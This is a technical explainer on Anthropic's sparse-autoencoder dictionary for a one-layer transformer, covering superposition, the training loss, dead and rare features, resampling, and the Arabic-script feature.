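# Reviewing an Entire Sparse Dictionary of a One-Layer Transformer

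## The model, the dictionary and the aim of reviewing all of it

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute. This requires parts that a person can understand one at a time, but individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. In October 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed using learned "features" instead. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, they trained a second network to describe the activity of a very small language model's 512 neurons in terms of these features, and they put every feature online. The full set of features that one such second network learns is called a dictionary, and the dictionary they examined most closely has 4,096 features.

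Publishing the whole set, not just the attractive examples, lets readers ask what share of the entries a person can interpret and whether the entries together account for what the model does. Both answers depend on the model and on how the team built the dictionary.

### A language model with one layer

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and gives each possible next token a probability. The model here is a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, with only one attention block and one MLP block. For each token, it keeps a vector of 128 numbers called the residual stream. The attention block adds information from earlier tokens to this vector. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, a feed-forward network, multiplies the vector by a matrix to get 512 numbers, sets the negative ones to zero (the ReLU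 function), and multiplies by a second matrix to get 128 numbers, which it adds to the residual stream. The dictionary decomposes the 512 numbers that the ReLU outputs, which are called the MLP activations, one per neuron. A final matrix turns the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the model converts the logits into probabilities.

Bricken and colleagues trained this model on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public text collection that leans heavily towards scientific writing. Robert Huben estimates in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023) that the model has about 13 million parameters, of which only some 200,000 lie outside the tables that translate tokens into vectors and back. A model of this size would normally be trained on far less text, but the team overtrained it on purpose, guessing that a very long training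 run would give cleaner internal representations.

### Why neurons fail as units

One of the 512 neurons responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and they call a unit that responds to only one thing monosemantic. Polysemantic neurons also occur in image classifiers such as Inception v1, where a single neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. An observer learns very little from seeing that such a neuron is active, and nobody can explain the network in terms of parts whose meaning changes from one input to the next.

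The leading explanation comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), an earlier Anthropic paper with several of the same authors. It proposes that a layer gives each feature a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of proportions across many neurons, instead of a neuron of its own. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. A network could use these to represent more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. Superposition causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, any feature whose direction overlaps with it looks slightly active too. If each feature is active on few inputs, overlapping features are seldom active together, and a ReLU can cut off the small false signals.

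In the smallest case, feature A pushes a single quantity up and feature B pushes it down. A decoder that takes the positive part as A and the negative part as B goes wrong only when both occur at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that as the two features get rarer, such a decoder recovers both almost perfectly, while any purely linear decoder misses at least half of the variance of each. Elhage and colleagues saw this arrangement emerge in small networks that they trained to squeeze 20 artificial features through 5 dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, it packed in more of them, at first in opposite pairs like A and B.

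The experimenters knew the correct features in those experiments because they had made them up, but there is no known set to check against for a language model. Shi and colleagues, writing in September 2026, still describe the features of trained networks as usually unknown, so a dictionary is an estimate of something that nobody has seen directly. If the model does have a definite set of units, its "true features", the dictionary may match them well or badly.

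Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, and this affected the choice of method. Bricken and colleagues tried to build a model whose neurons each had a single meaning. They even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. The team explains this with a small calculation. Suppose a neuron is either on or off, and four equally common situations, A to D, each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model is certain a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives better predictions. Because language models train on this kind of loss, the team stopped trying to prevent polysemantic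 neurons. Instead, they trained a model in the ordinary way and then looked for features in it.

### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

Dictionary learning is the old problem of finding a set of directions such that any activation vector can be rebuilt from a few of them. Powerful algorithms exist for it, but the team chose a weaker one, the sparse autoencoder, partly because it can handle billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might find features that the model itself cannot access. A sparse autoencoder is built much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at recovering features.

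Let x be the vector of 512 MLP activations on one token. The autoencoder first subtracts a learned offset b. The encoder then computes one number for each feature:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

The matrix E has one row per feature. For feature number i, the encoder multiplies the 512 centred activations by the 512 weights in row i, adds them up, adds a constant cᵢ, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. A negative cᵢ therefore works as a threshold. The result, fᵢ, is the feature's activation on that token. The decoder rebuilds the original vector from these numbers:

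x̂ = Df + b

Each column of D is a feature's direction, and training keeps every column at length one. The rebuilt vector is b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each direction dᵢ is scaled by fᵢ, how active its feature is. A feature here means the direction together with the encoder's rule for when it is active.

Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following loss small, averaged over many tokens:

loss = mean of (x − x̂)² over the 512 neurons + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

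The first term grows with the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of all feature activations multiplied by a constant λ that the researchers choose. A higher λ gives sparser but less faithful descriptions.

An example with two neurons shows what the penalty does. Suppose the dictionary has three directions of length one, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the offset b is zero, and the activation vector is (3, 4). Three units of the first direction plus four of the second rebuild the vector exactly, with an L1 penalty of 7. Five units of the third direction also rebuild it exactly, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), with a penalty of 5. The second penalty is smaller because the long side of a right triangle is shorter than the other two sides combined. The squared error is zero both times, so the description with one active feature has the lower loss. If t units of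 the third direction are used and the first two supply the rest, the penalty is 7 − 0.4t, which falls steadily until t reaches 5.

In the same example, if the third direction could grow to (6, 8), an activation of 0.5 would give the same reconstruction as 5, and the penalty would fall to a tenth without the activations becoming any sparser. Holding the directions at length one prevents this. The penalty also makes the reconstruction a little too short. When λ is above zero, the loss in this example is lowest when the single activation is 5 − λ rather than 5.

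The encoder cannot just reuse the decoder's directions. Multiplying (3, 4) by each of the three gives activations of 3, 4 and 5, and the reconstruction is then (6, 8), twice what it should be. An encoder row of (1, −0.75) corrects the first feature's activation, since it gives 0 on (3, 4) and still gives 1 on (1, 0). Bricken and colleagues found this kind of tilt in their trained dictionaries, where features with similar directions have encoder rows that point further apart. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher who replicated the work on another one-layer model and whose comment appears with the paper, measured a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a feature's encoder row and its decoder direction (1 would mean they point the same way).

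This penalty also has a drawback. Suppose the first direction stood for the word "the" and the second for physics text. The penalty would then favor adding a third entry for "the" in physics text, whether or not the model treats that combination as a unit. Bricken and colleagues raise this possibility, and the same question arises when dictionaries grow and features split.

### Training runs and their names

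To make training data, the team ran the model on 40 million passages from the Pile and kept the MLP activations for 250 tokens from each, which gave 10 billion vectors. They trained the autoencoder for a million steps on batches of 8,192 vectors, using a little over 8 billion vectors and none of them twice. The features looked sharper to the researchers with more training data. At set points early in training, the team used a resampling step to reinitialize features that had stopped firing.

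The team trained dictionaries of many sizes. They also trained a second transformer, B, with the same settings and data as the first, A, but a different random starting point. Each run's name gives the transformer, then the dictionary.

| Run | Transformer | Features | Features per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/0 | A | 512 | 1 |
| A/1 | A | 4,096 | 8 |
| A/2 | A | 16,384 | 32 |
| A/5 | A | 131,072 | 256 |
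| B/1 | B | 4,096 | 8 |

The series A/0 to A/5 keeps λ fixed while the dictionary grows. A third number identifies a feature, so A/1/3450 is feature 3450 of run A/1. A/1 has about 4.2 million encoder and decoder weights, about twenty times the number of parameters Huben counts outside the model's token tables. A/5 has about 134 million, ten times the parameter count of the whole model.

### Why one layer

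Anthropic researchers had already analysed a one-layer transformer with attention and no MLP, but their method fails once an MLP layer is added. Bricken and colleagues call the one-layer transformer with both attention and an MLP layer "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". A small model probably has fewer true features than a large one, so a dictionary of practical size might cover them all. Small dictionaries also take little compute to train, which allows many trial runs. For comparison, they calculate that a dictionary with 100 features per neuron for a single 10,000-neuron MLP layer in a large model would have about 20 billion parameters.

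A one-layer model also makes a feature's effect on the output easier to work out. Only fixed matrix multiplications and a rescaling step (layer normalisation) lie between the MLP activations and the logits, so one more unit of a feature raises or lowers each token's logit by about the same amount in any context. A researcher can read these amounts, called the feature's logit weights, almost directly off the model's matrices. In a deeper model, the feature's effect would pass through further attention and MLP blocks and depend on the context. The logit weights are useful as evidence because the autoencoder is trained only on activations. If a feature that fires on Arabic text also raises the probability of Arabic tokens, that agreement did not come from the autoencoder's training.

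The paper acknowledges that a model whose output is almost linear in its activations is a favourable place to look for features that are directions, so success there says less about deep models than one would like. For evidence beyond this model, it relies on other people's results. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the company Conjecture, had shown in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022) that an autoencoder with a single hidden layer and an L1 penalty recovers planted features from artificial data. Trenton Bricken commented on that report and replicated its result, and his paper credits Sharkey's group with settling on the autoencoder while Anthropic was still weighing several approaches. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, then applied the method to Pythia-70M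 and Pythia-410M, public models of 6 and 24 layers, mostly on the residual stream. Their features scored better on automated tests of interpretability than the alternatives they tried, though the lead shrank with depth and was minimal in the final layer. They trained on about 10 million tokens where Anthropic used 8 billion, which may partly explain the weak results in late layers. Their work supports the general idea, but it is rather thin evidence that everything seen in one layer carries over to deeper models.

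### What a complete list would be for

The aim of reviewing every feature, rather than only those relevant to a question such as how a model handles Arabic, comes from a passage about safety in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Elhage and colleagues wanted grounds for confidence that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive. Testing a model on examples cannot establish this. If researchers could list all the units of a network's computation and check each one, they could make statements about all of them, and they might also find dangers that nobody had thought to test for. This hope is called enumerative safety.

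Elhage and colleagues caution that any model that represents the world well will have features for deception, because the world contains deception, so finding such a feature proves little. They suggest that a subtler claim would be more useful, namely that none of the deception features takes part in certain circuits. A circuit is a set of connected features that together carry out some computation. Establishing that claim requires both the list of features and a map of their connections.

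Even producing the list is hard. It would have to be complete, each description would have to hold over the full range of the feature's activation, and whatever part of the activations the dictionary fails to reconstruct would have to be harmless. We can still learn a great deal about a model from a dictionary that misses one feature in twenty, but we can't use it to show that the model has no feature of a given kind. It is also unclear whether a finite list exists at all. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that trying to enumerate every feature relies on a strong assumption about how networks are put together, and that the weak versions of this assumption are probably true but the strong versions probably aren't.

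Anthropic's public statements in 2023 were hopeful. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) described resolving superposition as the foundation for the field's larger aims, and Anthropic's announcement of the October paper said that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models looked like "engineering rather than science". The paper leaves open whether models are in some deep sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. The one-layer model is useful here because its dictionary of 4,096 entries is small enough to consider reviewing in full, not because anyone worries that such a model could be deceptive.

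The team also had to review features because they had found no single number that could tell a good dictionary from a bad one. They tried a measure from information theory, but it did not track how interpretable the features seemed. Instead, they wanted a dictionary in which a person can say when each feature is active, each feature's effect on the output fits that description, and the features together account for a large part of what the MLP layer contributes.

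### What "reviewed" can mean

The team reviewed the whole dictionary only in the loosest sense, by publishing all of its features. Their website has pages for browsing 90 dictionaries, including A/1, with an entry for every feature. Each entry shows passages on which the feature fires at different strengths, the tokens it makes more or less likely, and how the model's predictions change when the feature is set to zero. Anyone can check any entry, though people may not have checked them all. Anthropic staff explored the features at what the acknowledgements call a "Feature Party", but the paper reports no scores from it.

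Automated scoring is a stricter form of review, and it can cover thousands of features. Claude, Anthropic's large language model, wrote a short explanation of a feature from sample passages, then used it to predict where the feature would fire on new passages. A good score means that a brief description predicts the feature's activity, but not that the description captures what the feature does for the model or that a person would find it convincing.

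Reviewing in the strictest sense means human judgement, which Bricken and colleagues trusted more than any other measure they had, but it is slow. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, blindly scored a random sample of 162 features and neurons, and the team studied four more features in depth. Even if all 162 had been features from A/1, they would have made up less than 4 per cent of the dictionary, so any claim about how a person would judge the whole set is an extrapolation from that sample.

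## Live, dead and very rare features in the dictionary

Bricken and colleagues based the shares they report for A/1 on 3,636 of its 4,096 features. They excluded 168 dead features, which fired on none of 100 million sampled tokens, and 292 ultralow-density features, which fired on fewer than one token in a million. Together these make up 11 per cent of the dictionary. Whether it is fair to exclude them depends on what these features are.

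### Feature density and the two humps

A feature's density is the fraction of tokens on which its activation is above zero. A feature with a density of 10⁻⁵ fires on one token in 100,000, or about 1,000 times in the sample of 100 million tokens. An ultralow-density feature fires fewer than 100 times in that sample, and a dead feature never fires in it. But a feature that fires on an average of one token in 100 million has a better than one-in-three chance of not firing in the sample. Some of the 168 dead features may therefore be the same kind of feature as the 292 ultralow-density ones, only rarer.

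Bricken and colleagues plotted the feature densities in each dictionary as a histogram on a logarithmic scale, and many of the histograms have two humps. In run A/16, the paper's example, the humps lie around 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵. The right-hand hump may itself be two, near 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. The team calls the right-hand hump the high density cluster, although a feature in the middle of it is active on only one token in 100,000.

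The paper says that almost all features in the denser cluster are interpretable and almost none in the rare cluster are. It calls this judgement anecdotal and gives no counts. The team used the number of features in the denser cluster, and the lowest density among them, as a quick gauge of how well a training run had gone.

A cut-off of one in a million falls between the two humps of A/16, but the humps overlap in runs with many features and a strong L1 penalty. The team could still separate them by adding two more statistics, the encoder's constant cᵢ and the dot product of the feature's encoder row with its decoder direction. This dot product is how much the encoder's sum for the feature grows when the MLP activations grow by one unit along the feature's direction. A value near 1 therefore means that the encoder reads back about as much of the direction as the decoder writes. In the earlier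 two-neuron example, the corrected row (1, −0.75) has a dot product of exactly 1 with its direction (1, 0).

Low density alone does not show that a feature is bad. Bricken and colleagues suppose that a language model has features of many densities, and that the rare ones are harder to learn because the training data contain fewer examples of them. Over 8 billion training vectors, a feature with a density of 10⁻⁵ fires about 80,000 times, and one with a density of 10⁻⁷ only about 800 times. Rarer features do appear in larger dictionaries.

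### How a feature dies

When the encoder's sum for a feature is negative, a small change to the encoder row leaves the activation at zero, so training gets no signal about how to change the row. A feature that is inactive on every input is therefore stuck, as Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) explain in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*.

The L1 penalty pushes features towards this state. Take a feature with direction d and activation f on some token, and let r be the part of the 512 MLP activations that the other features leave unexplained. The part of the loss that depends on f is

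|r − f d|² / 512 + λf

Slightly raising a feature's activation f lowers the training loss only if r·d − f is greater than 256λ, where r is the part of the input that the other features leave unexplained, d is the feature's direction and λ is the weight of the sparsity penalty. Otherwise, training lowers the feature's activation whenever it fires. A new feature starts with a random direction, and two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in absolute value, so many new features will fail to meet this condition. A feature survives if its direction becomes useful before the penalty stops it from firing.

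*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that features which start learning the common patterns late can improve little. By then, r in the formula is small. Bricken and colleagues found that more features died when the learning rate was too high, batches were too small, the data contained repetition or training ran for too many steps.

### Resampling

The team restarted dead features using mostly inputs on which the autoencoder was doing badly. At training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, they looked for features that had not fired in the last 12,500 steps, or about 102 million activation vectors. They computed the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 inputs and drew one input for each dead feature, with a probability proportional to the square of the input's loss.

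The team rescaled the chosen input to length one and used it as the feature's new direction. They set the encoder row to the same direction, at a fifth of the average length of the live features' rows, and reset cᵢ to zero. They also reset the optimiser's stored averages for these weights. The restarted feature points towards an input the dictionary reconstructs poorly, so it has a good chance of passing the test above. Its short encoder row makes it fire weakly at first, which limits the disturbance to the other features.

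Resampling the dead features worked better than leaving them alone or giving them fresh random weights, but it caused sudden jumps in the loss. Resampling too often made training diverge.

Two gaps in the procedure affect A/1's final count. The last check came at step 100,000 of a million, so the procedure did not revive features that died afterwards. The checks also treated a feature as dead only if it never fired. A feature with a density of 10⁻⁷ fires about ten times in 102 million vectors, so it would nearly always count as alive. Bricken and colleagues noticed that longer training kills more of the ultralow-density features, and they concluded that a feature can be effectively dead without being counted as dead.

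### One direction shared by thousands of rare features

Nanda also found the rare cluster in his replication, *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*. He used a public model with 2,048 neurons and the GELU activation function, a smooth relative of the ReLU, and trained a dictionary of 16,384 features on 2 billion tokens. He found no dead features, but about 60 per cent of the dictionary was in the rare cluster.

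That figure is not directly comparable with A/1's 7 per cent, because Nanda put his cut-off at one token in 10,000, a hundred times higher than Anthropic's. Late in his training run the rare features began to fire more often, until most of them fired on between 3 and 10 tokens in 100,000. Under Anthropic's cut-off, those features would have counted as live, although his histogram still had two separate humps. This suggests that the shape of the histogram is a better guide than any fixed cut-off. Nanda had also used a simpler form of resampling, with plain random weights, and he thought this might explain the size of his cluster.

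Nanda then compared the rare features' encoder rows and found that they were nearly all the same, with 97.5 per cent having a cosine similarity above 0.95 with their average. On one input, 95 per cent of the rare features fired together. Their decoder directions, however, had almost nothing in common. When he trained another autoencoder from a different random seed, it learned nearly the same shared encoder direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.96 between the two averages. This counts against the view that the cluster is only a leftover of random initialisation, which should differ between seeds. Nanda guessed that the direction reflected something true about the model, but he could not work out what. The texts on which it was strongest had no clear pattern, and it did not match the average MLP activation or a small set of neurons.

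Forcing the autoencoder's weights to be orthogonal to the shared direction did not help, as a new rare cluster formed around a different one. (Nanda's code also had a bug that let the decoder directions change length, which he says may have affected his other results.)

One reader suggested in the comments under Nanda's post that the rare features were on their way to being dead. A feature that never helps reconstruction does the least harm if its encoder row makes the ReLU's input negative on almost all the data. All useless features would then move towards the same row, and if that row is ruled out during training, another may do nearly as well. The reader also pointed out that in Anthropic's plot, the encoder-decoder dot products are scattered widely around 0 for the rare features but are close to 1 for the denser cluster. If this is right, the rare features should keep getting rarer during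 training. That fits what Bricken and colleagues saw with longer training, but not the upward drift in frequency in Nanda's run.

Anthropic's February 2024 *Circuits Updates*, an informal research note, identified the direction that the rare features share. These features put almost all of their encoder weight on a few of the transformer's neurons that are only weakly active over the whole dataset. The encoder first subtracts the offset b, so its input from a neuron whose output barely changes is nearly the same non-zero number on every token.

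Suppose such a neuron's output stays near 0.05 and its entry in b is 0.15. The encoder then receives about −0.1 from it, and a weight of 2 on that neuron adds −0.2 to the feature's sum on every token. The weight therefore acts as a hidden negative bias, equivalent to lowering cᵢ by 0.2. Whenever training reduces a feature's activation, it lowers cᵢ and also increases such weights. Features in the denser cluster have similar weights on the weakly active neurons, but also large weights on other neurons. A feature that never learned a useful direction has lost those other weights, leaving only the part that all features share.

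This would explain Nanda's result with two seeds, because both autoencoders were trained on the same transformer and so received input from the same weakly active neurons. It would also explain why the decoder directions look random, since no useful signal ever shaped them. The Anthropic researchers concluded that the cluster is just the familiar problem of the L1 penalty killing features before they learn a direction. They call this explanation a hypothesis and say they confirmed some of its implications on larger models.

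In very wide autoencoders, most features reportedly ended up in the cluster of very rare features. The size of a large dictionary can therefore be a poor guide to how many working features it has, even when few are strictly dead.

### Dead features after 2023

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for January 2024 reported that very large autoencoders could easily have more than half their features dead despite resampling. It proposed "ghost grads", an extra loss term that trains the dead features to predict whatever the live ones fail to reconstruct. The March instalment reported that other changes and bug fixes had made several of the team's earlier improvements unnecessary. A later Anthropic recipe on the Transformer Circuits Thread uses neither resampling nor ghost grads because fewer than 1 per cent of features are dead at the end of training. It raises λ from zero over the first 5 per cent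 of the run, which gives features some time to find a direction before the full penalty applies.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) that up to 90 per cent of features died without precautions. They cut this to 7 per cent in a dictionary of 16 million features by starting each encoder row in line with its decoder direction and adding a loss term for dead features. They report that only 12 million of the 34 million features in an earlier Anthropic dictionary were live. Anthropic's January 2025 *Circuits Updates* added a small penalty on features that do not fire, so that they still get a training signal.

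Simon and colleagues trained dictionaries with no dead features on every language model they tried. The same set-up left 72 per cent of features dead on the protein model AlphaFold3, where a few activation dimensions have large, nearly constant values that determine from the start whether a feature can fire. Subtracting the average activation removes this cause. Bricken and colleagues had already done something similar by starting b at the geometric median of the data, so these constant values probably explain few of A/1's dead features. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that standard ReLU autoencoders with about 4,000 features, the size of A/1, still have about 20 per cent dead, and that its own training method brings this close to zero.

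These counts depend on how "dead" is defined. Gao and colleagues call a feature dead if it hasn't fired for 10 million tokens, a tenth of the sample used for A/1. *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests a possible threshold of firing on 0.01 per cent of tokens, but notes that it should vary with the setting. Features in Anthropic's dictionaries typically have densities between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁶, so that threshold would exclude many that the 2023 paper treats as live. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests autoencoders on artificial data, found that some of its "dead" features still fire occasionally, and interprets this as a sign that training has settled into a poor solution.

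### What the exclusion does to the results

Excluding the 168 dead features is harmless when judging interpretability, because a feature that never fires gives an annotator nothing to interpret. Excluding the 292 rare features could matter. If 90 per cent of the 3,636 remaining features were interpretable and none of the 292 were, the share would be 83 per cent among all features that fired and 80 per cent among all 4,096 entries. The exclusion can therefore raise a headline figure by several points, but it can't make a mostly uninterpretable dictionary look mostly interpretable.

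In a very wide dictionary, 60 per cent of the features might be in the rare cluster, with none of them interpretable. Even if 90 per cent of the other features were interpretable, that would be only 36 per cent of the whole dictionary. Percentages calculated only over live features are therefore hard to compare between dictionaries of different sizes unless the number of excluded features is also given.

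There is a fairly good case that the 292 features are debris. The team excluded them for "other atypical properties" as well as for their low density, and the encoder statistics that identify such features do not depend on whether anyone finds them interpretable. Nanda also found that removing his rare features, which made up 60 per cent of his dictionary, reduced the loss recovered only from 92 to 91 per cent. In A/1, the 292 features together can be active on at most 292 tokens in a million, so they can hardly affect the model's average performance.

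The case is weaker because Bricken and colleagues give no interpretability scores for these features, and a real feature for something very rare would also have a low density. With fewer than 100 firings in the sample, an annotator might struggle to recognise it. A few such features among the 292 would not affect a claim about the typical feature, but they would matter for enumerative safety, where the feature of interest may fire on almost no ordinary text. The 460 excluded entries are also capacity that training failed to use, and anything in the model they might have captured must be either in the other 3,636 entries or in the reconstruction error.

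## Close study of four features

Bricken and colleagues studied four live features from A/1 in detail. One fires on Arabic script, one on DNA sequences, one on Hebrew, and one on base64, a way of writing binary data as text with 64 characters. For each feature, they tried to show specificity (when the feature is on, its context is usually present) and sensitivity (when the context is present, the feature is usually on). They also tried to show that the feature changes the model's predictions in a way that fits the context, and that no single neuron is equivalent to it. They found a close match for each feature in run B/1.

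Most of the effort in these four studies went into specificity, because a feature that fires only in one rare context cannot be polysemantic in the usual way.

Bricken and colleagues call the four features cherry-picked. They chose contexts that a short program can recognise from the characters alone, and they note that such a program would be hard to write for, say, text about fantasy games. They therefore offer the four features as an existence proof. Because these four were chosen from 3,636 for being easy to test, they can't be used to estimate how many others are as good.

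### Scoring text independently of the feature

Measuring specificity requires a label for each token that does not depend on the feature. The team built a "computational proxy" for each context, which scores a string of text s as follows:

score(s) = log( P(s | context) / P(s) )

The numerator is the probability of the string s if the text came from the context in question. The denominator is its probability in the whole dataset, which the team estimated by multiplying the overall frequencies of the tokens in s. A positive score means the string is more likely in that context than in general text. The team chose a log-likelihood ratio because features act on the logits, which are also logarithmic, so training should push features to track log-likelihoods.

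For DNA, the team treats the context as a random sequence of the letters A, T, C and G, each with probability ¼. Suppose the string AGTGCC consists of two tokens, AGT and GCC, each with an invented frequency of one in a million tokens in the dataset. Then P(s | DNA) is (¼)⁶, or about 1 in 4,096, and P(s) is one in a trillion. The ratio is about 244 million, and its natural logarithm is 19.3, so the proxy labels the string as DNA.

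The proxy can be misleading for a single token. In DNA, CAT has a probability of 1 in 64. If it makes up one in 100,000 tokens of the dataset, it scores 7.4, even in a passage about a CAT scan. The team therefore always scored groups of at least two tokens for DNA. A feature's activation can also depend on the text before the current token, so the proxy is the highest score among strings of different lengths that end at that token.

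The proxy can also be too strict. For base64, the team gives any character outside the alphabet a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. If the same rule applies to DNA, a space between TGG and AGT lowers the score to −3.7, using the same invented frequencies, even though a biologist would still call TGG AGT a DNA sequence.

The Arabic and Hebrew proxies use Bayes' rule, which gives P(s | Arabic) = P(Arabic | s) × P(s) / P(Arabic). Dividing by P(s) and taking the log gives log( P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic) ). Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, puts Arabic script in its own blocks, so the team set P(Arabic | s) to 1 if every character comes from those blocks and to 10⁻¹⁰ otherwise. Arabic makes up about 0.13 per cent of tokens, so the score is about 6.6 for a purely Arabic string and −16.4 for one containing anything else. Spaces and punctuation shared with other scripts count as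 non-Arabic, even in the middle of an Arabic sentence. For tokens that are only part of a character, the team sampled real occurrences and used the fraction that came from Arabic script.

### When the Arabic feature fires

Feature A/1/3450 responds to text in Arabic, Farsi, Urdu and possibly other languages that use Arabic script. The script makes up 0.13 per cent of all tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature is active, more than 600 times the base rate. This share rises from 25 per cent when the feature is barely active to 98 per cent when the activation is above 5. Even the weakest activations therefore make Arabic script much more likely than the base rate, although most of those tokens are something else.

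Strong activations affect the model's output more, since an activation of 6 moves the logits about twelve times as far as one of 0.5. When Bricken and colleagues weighted the feature's activations by strength, most of the total came from text in Arabic script.

The feature does less well on sensitivity. In the team's random examples, it failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the". Another Arabic feature, A/1/3134, fired on exactly those five. The tokeniser also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens. A/1/3450 typically fires only on the second, and A/1/3399 fires on the first.

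Over 40 million tokens, the feature's activation has a correlation of 0.74 with the proxy. If the feature and the proxy were both on/off signals, the correlation for a context this rare would be roughly the square root of specificity times sensitivity. With a specificity of 0.81, a correlation of 0.74 would then imply a sensitivity of about two thirds. This is only a rough guide because the feature's activations vary in strength, but it suggests that the feature covers most of the context and that other features cover the sizeable remainder.

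The gap at "al-" looks like what researchers now call feature absorption, in which a broad feature doesn't fire on cases that a narrower feature covers. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) showed that features that look monosemantic can fail to fire where they should. The sparsity penalty encourages this, since one active feature usually incurs a smaller penalty than two.

Such gaps are hard to see by reading the examples on which a feature fires. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for them without a proxy. They gave a language model 15 passages that activate a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages also activated the feature. They tested features from a dictionary of about a million for Google's Gemma 2 2B, and 1,347 of these had high automated interpretability scores. Of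 those 1,347, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. Poor imitations do not explain the failures, because blinded annotators rated 79 per cent of the passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, against 83 per cent for genuine examples. However, the test excluded nearly four fifths of the sampled features because they were too rare or did not fire on shortened versions of their own examples. The rate of poor sensitivity could be quite different among those.

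### What the Arabic feature does to the output

Bricken and colleagues checked in three ways that the model actually uses the feature.

They first computed the feature's logit weights by multiplying its direction by the matrices that lead from the MLP activations to the logits, using a fixed approximation of layer normalisation. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they shifted the weights to make the median zero. If a token's logit weight is 0.5 and the feature's activation is 5, the token's logit rises by 2.5, which multiplies its odds relative to a token whose weight is zero by about 12.

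For A/1/3450, most tokens are in a large hump around zero. A much smaller hump far to the right seems to consist of Arabic characters and byte tokens used to write them, so the feature appears to make more Arabic likelier. This calculation could overstate the feature's role because the weights might be too small to matter, the feature might fire only where other features have made these tokens very unlikely, or the approximation of layer normalisation might be poor.

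Ablation tests the feature's effect directly. The team ran a passage through the model up to the MLP activations, computed the feature's activation f at each token, and subtracted f times the feature's direction. They left everything else unchanged, including whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct, and ran the rest of the model. In one short passage where the feature was active on every token, removing it made all the tokens in Arabic script less likely and the full stop more likely. The pattern was the same at about half the activation strength, but the effects were smaller. The only tokens the feature made less likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts.

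For the third test, pinning, the team prompted the model with the numbers from 1 to 10, separated by commas, a sequence with an obvious continuation. They then fixed A/1/3450 at its highest observed value and sampled text. The output matched their interpretation of the feature. Pinning puts the model in a state it would rarely if ever reach on real text, since a list of numbers gives no reason to expect Arabic. It therefore shows what effect the direction can have on the output, but ablation on real passages is better evidence of what the model uses it for.

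Later work has made researchers more careful about reading logit weights on their own. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, argue that the hump around zero consists largely of accidental connections, called interference weights. These arise because a model that squeezes many features through a small residual stream can't set the connection between every feature and every token separately. They trained small networks to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions and found a histogram much like that of the Hebrew feature. In these networks they could test whether each weight helped by removing it, and the weights in the central hump mostly did not. They describe the note as very preliminary.

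Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for the same thing in a new one-layer language model, which they split into 4,096 features with a method related to the sparse autoencoder. They measured a weight's "helpfulness" as the average rise in the model's loss when they removed it. For a feature that fires on Chinese text, the largest logit weights point to pieces of Chinese characters and are very helpful. Another feature fires mainly on the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest logit weights point to Arabic-script tokens and are ineffective or harmful. Someone who named that feature from its largest logit weights alone would have called it an Arabic feature. The case for A/1/3450 is safer because its firing, logit weights and ablations all agree.

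### Looking for the Arabic feature among the neurons

The direction of A/1/3450, the Arabic feature, combines many neurons. Of its 512 coefficients, 27 are at least 0.1 in size. If dictionary learning had only picked out an unusually clean neuron, one coefficient would be 1 and the other 511 would be zero. The three coefficients largest in size are all negative, which means that the feature lowers those neurons' values in the reconstruction, so a search for the texts that most excite any of those neurons would never turn up Arabic.

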